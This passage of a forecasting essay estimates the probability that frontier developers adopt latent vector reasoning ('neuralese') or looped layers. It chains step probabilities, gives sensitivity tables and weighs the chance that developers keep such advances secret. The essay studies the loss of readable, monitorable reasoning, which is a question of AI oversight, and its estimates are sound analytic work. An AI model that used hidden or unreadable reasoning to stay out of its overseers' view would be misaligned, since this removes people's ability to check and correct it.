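All the numbers are illustrative. They are judgements based on the evidence so far, and another person could reasonably choose different ones.

The estimated probability that long chains of vectors will clearly beat text in a frontier-sized model is 30%, with a range of 10 to 60%. The low end reflects published experiments, in which accuracy stops rising after a few dozen vectors at most and no model above 14 billion parameters has beaten text by using them. The high end allows for secret results and for research that keeps accelerating.

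**The estimated probability that the gain justifies the computing power used in training is 70%, with a range of 40 to 90%.** Training a model through a long chain of reasoning steps could use as much computing power as the model saves by writing less. But a developer may be able to convert a finished model with little computing power, and would then save some every time someone uses it.

**The estimated chance that a leading developer adopts the architecture in time is 60%, with a range of 30 to 90%.** Adoption could be slow because OpenAI now says that monitorability will limit its progress, and because a new model takes months to train and test. But a developer might hurry if it saw a rival gain six months.

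The estimated probability that the public learns of the breakthrough is 60%, with a range of 40 to 90%. OpenAI hasn't confirmed Astra's loops after three months, but a model with no readable reasoning would be harder to hide from evaluators, regulators and users.

The central values give

$$0.30 \times 0.70 \times 0.60 \times 0.60 \approx 7.6\%$$

The chance that a developer uses neuralese, publicly or in secret, is 12.6%. In the next table, one step changes at a time while the others stay at their central values.

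| Step | Forecast at its low value | Forecast at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Beats text at scale | 2.5% | 15.1% |
| Pays after training costs | 4.3% | 9.7% |
| A developer adopts it | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| The public learns of it | 5.0% | 11.3% |

The forecast depends most on whether vectors beat text at scale, which changes the result by a factor of six. Adoption changes it by a factor of three, and the other two steps by a little over two each. Because the forecast multiplies the four steps together, each factor is the top of that step's range divided by the bottom, so the ranking is only as reliable as the ranges. The range for whether vectors beat text should be the widest, since nobody outside the companies has seen a test at frontier scale.

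The forecast ranges from 0.5% if every step takes its low value to 44% if every step takes its high value. Automated research affects the forecast mainly through the first step. Without any speed-up from it, 20% might be a fairer central value for that step than 30%, and the forecast would fall to 5%. Losing two of the 25 months to pauses would lower the forecast by roughly half a percentage point if the chance is about proportional to the time available.

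For April 2027, the same method gives a much lower figure, 0.7%. With four months left, the estimates behind it seem generous: 8% for the first step, 30% for adoption and 40% for public knowledge. The shortest lag among the four earlier ideas was seven months. The forecast in *AI 2027* is easier to meet because it requires only a better tradeoff, not adoption or publicity.

Chains like this tend to come out too low. They leave out other routes, and one of them is important here. Most measured gains from latent reasoning are in speed, so a developer might adopt vectors that only match text but cost much less. If that has a 15% chance when vectors don't beat text, a 30% chance of adoption and a 60% chance of becoming known, it adds

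$$0.70 \times 0.15 \times 0.30 \times 0.60 \approx 1.9\%$$

and brings the total to about 9.5%.

Small chances also add up over time. Lifland told AXRP that if something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a forecaster who always picks the likelier outcome will wrongly predict that it never happens. Over 25 months, it has a 53% chance of happening at least once. The 12.6% chance of adoption works out to only about half a percent a month, so a long run of uneventful months is weak evidence against adoption.

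The Manifold market on at least one leading model was far higher, at 66% for January 2029. The four steps would each need a probability of about 90% to produce that figure. Part of the difference comes from the market's looser criterion, which a few latent steps inside an ordinary chain of thought could meet. The rest is real disagreement, though the market had only seven traders.

### When one cause drives several steps

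A very large gain would make every later step more likely, which the calculation so far ignores. Reasoning models are a recent example. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. DeepSeek released a rival to o1-preview within four months, and the gain was large enough that nobody had to argue about whether it was worth the cost.

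Suppose that the 30% chance of beating text consists of a 10% chance of a very large gain and a 20% chance of a modest one. The later steps have the same average values as before, but they now depend on which of these happens:

| | Very large gain | Modest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this gain | 10% | 20% |
| Pays after training costs | 95% | 57.5% |
| A developer adopts it | 90% | 45% |
| The public learns of it | 80% | 50% |
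| All of these together | 6.8% | 2.6% |

The total is 9.4% instead of 7.6%. Almost three quarters of it comes from the very large gain, although that makes up only a third of the cases in which vectors beat text. A forecast of neuralese therefore depends mostly on whether the gain will be very large. A series of modest but real improvements would do much less to bring it about.

Dependence can also work in the other direction, because a developer with a very large advantage has more reason to keep it secret. If the chance that the public learns of a very large gain is 30% instead of 80%, the forecast falls to 5.2%, while the chance that a developer is using neuralese stays at about 14%. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports a reason to take this seriously. METR saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk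 report and concluded that the public one understated how fast progress was accelerating.

A serious accident would be another shared cause, because it could all at once stop training, make developers less willing to give up readable reasoning, and prompt regulators to step in.

### The same exercise for looped layers

The forecast is very different under the weakest definition, which counts any reuse of the same layers before the next token. If The Information's report is right, OpenAI has already found that loops help, decided that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and adopted them. Three of the four steps would then come true together, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

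It makes more sense to start with the report. Give it an 80% chance of being right. If it is wrong, give some leading developer a 50% chance of adopting loops by the end of 2028 anyway. The chance of use by then is

$$0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.50 = 90\%$$

The forecast is 63% if there is a 70% chance that the public gets confirmation from a company, an outside evaluator or a published model. These numbers are also illustrative.

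| Unknown | Low | High | Forecast at the low value | Forecast at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report about Astra is right | 60% | 95% | 56.0% | 68.3% |
| If not, a leading developer adopts loops anyway | 25% | 75% | 59.5% | 66.5% |
| The public gets confirmation | 40% | 95% | 36.0% | 85.5% |

The report relied on one unnamed source, but OpenAI hasn't denied it in the three months since. If the report is wrong, the remaining evidence for loops is the savings reported for mixture-of-experts models, while the evidence against them is the fine-tuning tests in which loops helped only the smallest model. Confirmation could take a long time if OpenAI stays silent, but it could come quickly if a developer of open models releases a large looped model, since anyone could inspect its design.

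For looped layers, public confirmation moves the forecast by almost 50 percentage points, four times as much as doubts about the report. OpenAI could remove most of that uncertainty with a one-sentence statement. For full neuralese, even if every company published its designs now, that would not resolve the largest unknown unless one of them has already trained a large model to reason in long chains of vectors.
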